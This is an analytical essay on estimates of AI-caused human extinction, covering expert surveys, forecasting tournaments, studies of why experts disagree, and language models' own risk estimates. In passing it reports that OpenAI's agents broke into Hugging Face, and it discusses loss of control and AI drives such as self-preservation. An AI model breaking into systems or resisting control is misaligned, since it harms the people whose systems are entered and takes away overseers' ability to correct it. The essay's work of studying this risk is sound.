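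A low estimate can also mislead governments if it already assumes that they will regulate AI, as another comment under Hanania's article points out. If a government cited such an estimate as a reason not to regulate, the estimate would be wrong because its assumption would no longer hold.

### Pascal's wager

Blaise Pascal argued that believing in God is rational however unlikely God's existence may be, because the possible reward is infinite. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same reasoning in parts of the AI safety community. If extinction is unfathomably bad because it prevents all future lives, then even a minute chance outweighs every other problem, and nobody has to show that the chance is larger.

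The comparison to Pascal's wager is a good objection to arguments that rely on a minute probability, but a 20% risk isn't minute. Someone who refuses to play Russian roulette with one bullet in six chambers is refusing a risk of about 17%, and nobody would accuse him of falling for Pascal's wager. He doesn't need to consider future generations to justify refusing, either.

This reply doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's further point that even a 1% risk to billions of living people would justify drastic policies, so a great deal depends on whether the 1% has any basis. The same is true of 20%. Someone who chooses 20% only because nobody can rule it out is close to Pascal's position after all, because nobody can rule out that her preferred policy would make extinction more likely, too.

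Gowers comes closer to the wager when he explains why mathematicians should work on AI safety. He writes that if they can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. The arithmetic is right if he means 0.1 percentage points, but if they can reduce the probability by only one in a billion, the expected number is eight. Whether a group of mathematicians can achieve the larger reduction is at least as hard to estimate as the risk itself.

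## What do researchers and forecasters estimate?

There is no validated model of extinction, so many people rely on expert opinion. AI Impacts has asked AI researchers about the danger in several large surveys since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, has put similar questions to superforecasters. A sizeable minority of the researchers put the chance of a disaster on the scale of extinction at 20% or more, while the typical superforecaster puts the chance of extinction by AI below 1%.

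### The AI Impacts surveys

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. Its general question on extinction asked how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), 1,321 researchers answered this question. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Excluding the most extreme tenth of answers, the estimates ranged from 0% to 70%.

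The mean is three times the median because high answers pull it up. If nine people say 5% and one says 95%, the median is 5% and the mean is 14%. The mean therefore overstates how worried the typical researcher is, but the median alone doesn't show that some researchers think disaster is more likely than not.

AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median answer to the general question was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Hanania reports that a quarter of researchers answered 1% or less and a quarter answered 25% or more, and concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

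The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. Many people choose 5% or 10% because they like round numbers, so a few people changing their minds can move the median from one to the other. The small rise in the mean is probably a better guide to how much opinion changed.

These researchers answered a year and a half before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. After the attack, in early October 2026, the website Cybernews polled a smaller group of 103 researchers. Over four in ten gave at least a 10% chance to a catastrophe caused by AI this century, according to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*. That is slightly below the 51% who gave at least 10% in December 2024, so the poll provides no evidence that the summer's incidents raised the figure. But the questions were different, and with 103 people, chance alone could easily move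 the result by ten points.

### How many researchers say 20% or more?

Portfolio reports the December 2024 results for three versions of the question combined, with 1,489 answers. Of these, 51% were at least 10% and 26% were at least 25%, so the share at 20% or more lies between 26% and 51%. A smooth curve through the two points on a logarithmic scale, which suits answers that differ by large factors, gives about 32%, so roughly a third is a reasonable guess.

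The question those researchers answered covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction, which raises the answer, so they were not all saying that the risk of extinction is 20%. It also asks for the overall risk, which anyone who doubts that superintelligence is coming would put lower than the risk if it is built. In the Cybernews poll, 69.6% of respondents thought superintelligence would need a technological breakthrough.

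If all of the danger comes from superintelligence, the risk of extinction from building it is the researcher's survey answer, multiplied by the share of these disasters in which everyone dies and divided by the chance that somebody builds superintelligence. The table shows the survey answer that would imply a 20% risk.

| Chance that somebody builds superintelligence | Everyone dies in half of the disasters | Everyone dies in a quarter of the disasters |
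|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 36% | 72% |

A researcher who answered 20% might therefore put the risk of extinction from building superintelligence at 20%, or at less than 6%. The median researcher's answer of 10% corresponds to a risk between about 3% and 10%. In three of the four cases, fewer than 26% of researchers would reach a 20% risk, because they would need to have answered well above 25%. Even assuming superintelligence is built, probably only a minority of AI researchers would put the risk of extinction at 20% or more, although that view is far from fringe.

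### Does the wording decide the answer?

In the 2022 survey, the median answer to the general question was 5%. When respondents were asked only about extinction or disempowerment that happens because people can't control advanced AI, the median was 10% (Grace 2022). But losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such a disaster, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. Mentioning a cause probably made the disaster easier to imagine.

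AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* on the survey's methods that it asked about outcomes as bad as extinction in four ways. In 2023 three of the medians were 5% and one was 10%, so a single badly worded question can't explain the result. But the similarity is a weakness, because some of the differences between the questions should have changed the answers. A risk over the next hundred years should be lower than a risk over all time, unless nearly all the danger comes in the first century. If people give about the same number for both, they may be expressing their general worry instead of answering the particular question.

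Researchers' forecasts of AI progress depend even more on the wording of the question. In December 2024, they gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. The two achievements sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts doesn't know why the answers are 56 years apart.

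Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that asking researchers for the probability of extinction already promotes the idea that AI could cause it. The objection has some force, because when other researchers asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. But that result doesn't contradict the AI Impacts surveys, since a person can think there is a 10% chance of a terrible outcome in the distant future and still worry more about deepfakes this year. The AI Impacts question also doesn't force anyone to give a high number. A quarter of the researchers who answered it wrote 1% or less.

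The researchers' answers to another question are a better reason to wonder how seriously they meant their percentages. Asked which pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% chose slower, 29% the current pace and 34% faster. But 51% gave at least a 10% risk of disaster. If the groups who answered the two questions were alike, at least 17% of researchers gave a risk that high without preferring slower development. They may think a delay would not help, or that the benefits are worth the risk. Some may not believe their risk estimates in the way they believe their other opinions.

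### Who answered, and who didn't

AI Impacts sent its 2024 invitation to 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 responses, or about 10%. It removed responses from people it had invited by mistake and analysed the remaining 1,580. If researchers who worry about AI were more likely to respond, the published figures are too high.

If researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to respond as the others, they would make up only about 26% of everyone invited, not 51%. Those who put it at 25% or more would make up about 13%, not 26%. If the less worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, the share giving at least 10% would instead be about 76%. A bias of that size could greatly change the results, but it couldn't eliminate high estimates.

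A threefold bias is probably too much to assume. In *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, AI Impacts explains that in 2022 it usually paid participants and described the survey broadly, without mentioning AI risk. Grace and colleagues also found that most groups responded to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That doesn't rule out bias, because worried researchers within any group may still have been more likely to answer.

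The choice of whom to invite can also skew the results. AI Impacts warns that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws on. These researchers may know more about the most capable systems, but they also have the strongest financial interest in building them, so it is unclear whether their underrepresentation raises or lowers the figures.

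Selection bias is a much bigger problem in collections of interviews. In the autumn of 2026, the non-profit Palisade Research published videos of twelve current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom spoke openly about extinction. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade says that it found them through its own contacts and that people on safety teams were overrepresented. The videos are good evidence that some insiders are frightened, but they don't show how many.

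### The forecasting tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. This question didn't include disempowerment. The experts' median was 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Both figures are estimates of the overall risk by 2100, so they allow for the chance that nobody builds superintelligence by then. If extinction could come only through superintelligence, an expert who gave 3% could believe that building it carries a 20% risk only if he put the chance of anyone building it by 2100 at 15% or less. A superforecaster who gave 0.38% would have to put that chance at 1.9% or less. Few people who follow AI would now put it so low, so the superforecasters' median is very hard to reconcile with a 20% risk from building superintelligence.

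The eightfold difference was surprising because the two groups had exchanged arguments, so the institute tried again. It had a small group of people concerned about AI and a small group of sceptics discuss the danger at length. The concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) reports that months of structured discussion produced little convergence.

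Two groups can respond correctly to the same strong evidence and end up further apart. The concerned group's estimate of 25% is odds of 1 to 3, and the sceptical group's 0.1% is odds of 1 to 999, so the concerned group's odds are 333 times higher. Suppose both groups see evidence that they agree is ten times as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Each group should multiply its odds by ten, which takes the concerned group to 77% and the sceptical group to about 1%. The gap between them grows from 25 to 76 percentage points.

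As long as the groups agree on how strong each piece of evidence is, their odds stay 333 times apart. Their percentages would then converge only if the evidence pushed both estimates close to 0% or 100%. Otherwise, one group has to change its mind about what the evidence means or what its starting estimate should have been. Perhaps the sceptics started too low because they compared AI to ordinary technologies, or the others started too high because they had spent years thinking about disasters. Discussion can reveal these starting points, but it apparently did little to change them.

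### Is it a matter of knowledge?

One explanation for such disagreements is that the less worried experts don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, about one in ten of whom worked on AI safety. Instrumental convergence is the claim that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power, and 63% of the participants had never heard of it or knew only the name. (Field writes in the abstract that just 21% had heard of it, but 21% is the share who knew it fairly well or better.) A third had never heard of the alignment problem or knew only the name.

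Participants who knew these ideas were more worried. Among those who knew fairly well about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems as they become more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

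The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried is thin. People who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that the catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, which means that knowledge is associated with about 5% of the variation in opinion. People who are already worried could also be more likely to read about AI safety. A sceptic could add that knowing more about a field's ideas doesn't make someone a better judge of whether they are true.

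Field also tested whether arguments change minds. Each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings, including a summary of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention extinction. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not enough to show that the reading had any effect. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, the warnings should probably have raised concern more. However, one short passage can't make someone familiar with a field, and only 87 of the 111 participants reached the last part of the survey.

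The discussion between the concerned and sceptical groups is stronger evidence against this explanation. Its participants spent far longer on the arguments than Field's participants did, and their estimates still differed by a factor of hundreds. Ignorance may explain why some researchers say 0%, but it can't explain most of the disagreement among people who have studied the question.

Field found that opinions tend to come in two sets. People who think future AI systems will be tools without goals also tend to think that humans can switch them off and that warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Others expect advanced systems to develop drives of their own, such as self-preservation, and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. A person's answers to separate questions may therefore all come from one picture of what AI is. Multiplying that person's probabilities for several steps would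 then be a problem, because the probabilities would be less independent than they look.

### Facts, causes and values

Koçak, Puranam and Truong looked for exactly where people disagree about AI. They used language models to extract guests' conclusions about AI, and the premises they gave, from almost 500 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast released between 2018 and 2026. Guests reached 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones about existential risk. The models compared these in over 9,000 pairs of one optimistic and one pessimistic conclusion, found that 82% of the pairs actually contradicted each other, and traced each contradiction to the premises behind it.

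| Kind of premise | Share of all premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is good or bad | 16.6% | 11.1% |

The guests talked most about present facts, but disagreed about them only half as often as one would expect from the amount of discussion. They disagreed far more about causes and the future. Values were an even smaller source of disagreement, which isn't surprising because hardly anyone favours extinction.

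One of the pairs is Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher who thinks the catastrophic risks are overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently. They agree about what AI can do now. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and defences to improve with it, so that people's own AI assistants can block attacks by other AI systems. Yampolskiy answers that one failure would be final, and that permanent safety would be like keeping an enormous program free of bugs for a hundred years. They disagree mostly about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and whether people could recover from a failure. These are also two of the weakest points in the default argument's case for near-certainty.

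The study is limited because podcast guests aren't a sample of experts, and people don't always say in public what really convinced them. Language models also did nearly all of the sorting, although two human reviewers had no objection to 196 of 200 extracted arguments. But the same pattern appeared when the concerned and sceptical groups talked to each other for months. Better information about today's AI systems may therefore resolve less of the disagreement than people hope, because both sides already accept most of that information but draw different conclusions from it.

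### How good are forecasters at predicting AI?

Even if the dispute is largely about the future, a superforecaster's skill on short-range questions doesn't establish that their estimate of extinction risk is right. But a record of underestimating AI progress would be a reason to doubt a low estimate.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, members of the public and its own expert panel to forecast METR's measure of AI ability. This measure is the length of software task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours from the experts, 3.5 from the superforecasters and 3 from the public.

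Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. In May the UK's AI Security Institute calculated that the same measure had been doubling every 4.2 months, a rate that would take it to about six hours by the end of the year. The superforecasters were therefore expecting a marked slowdown, as were the experts. The experts' median date for AI systems managing eight-hour tasks was 2030, compared with 2028 for the superforecasters.

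Superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts did on this question, so they do not always underestimate AI. A forecaster who wrongly expects progress to slow will put the overall risk by 2100 too low, because she will underestimate the chance that superintelligence arrives by then. Her estimate of the risk if it does arrive may be unaffected, unless she was counting on slow progress to give developers time.

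The institute's panel was also asked what share of its members would later say that the world most closely resembled a scenario of rapid AI progress. The result, 23%, originally looked like the probability of rapid progress by 2030. But an expert who is sure that progress will be rapid could still expect only 23% of her colleagues to say so. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* thanks the institute for correcting its report after criticism.

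### Catastrophes that fall short of extinction

In late spring 2026 the institute also asked about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's people. Insider.gr, in a Greek summary of a *Bloomberg* article, calls the institute's surveys the best attempt it knows of to answer whether AI will kill us all. It says that nobody knows, and that AI probably won't, but that the chances are still worryingly high.

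An estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity is only an upper limit on the risk of extinction. Killing 10% would leave more than seven billion people alive, and RAND's work suggests that killing the last few million would be much harder than killing the first 800 million. The limit is most informative when it is low. If a forecaster gives a 2% chance of such a catastrophe, her estimate for extinction over the same period can't be higher than 2%, but if she gives 20%, her estimate for extinction could be almost anything below that.

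Other studies use an even lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts considered 24 kinds of risk. They judged that 18 of them had a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years under business as usual. The study's examples of a catastrophic outcome were more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina cost more than that. The experts could easily be right about all 18 risks without AI coming close to causing human extinction.

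### What 241 language models answer

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the general question from the 2023 survey, several times each. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, so almost none reached 20%. The models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

The models' agreement is striking because human researchers' answers varied five times as widely, by the usual statistical measure of spread. But agreement is only impressive when it is reached independently, and language models learn from much of the same writing, including published surveys of AI experts. 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers aligned them. The models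 therefore don't provide 241 independent opinions.

Two results are harder to explain as simple repetition. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. For a typical model, the figure rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Models that reasoned for longer gave about the same estimate but a higher upper end to their range. The higher estimates from more expensive models might come from a better understanding of the danger, or just from recalling more of what pessimists have written. Price is also only a rough guide to capability.

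Newer models didn't give higher estimates than older ones, although AI had become far more capable. If the estimates were based on AI's capabilities, one might have expected them to rise. Kauk suggests testing whether models give similar estimates when developers leave published figures out of the training data. A 10% estimate from a model trained without those figures would be more informative than all 241 existing results.
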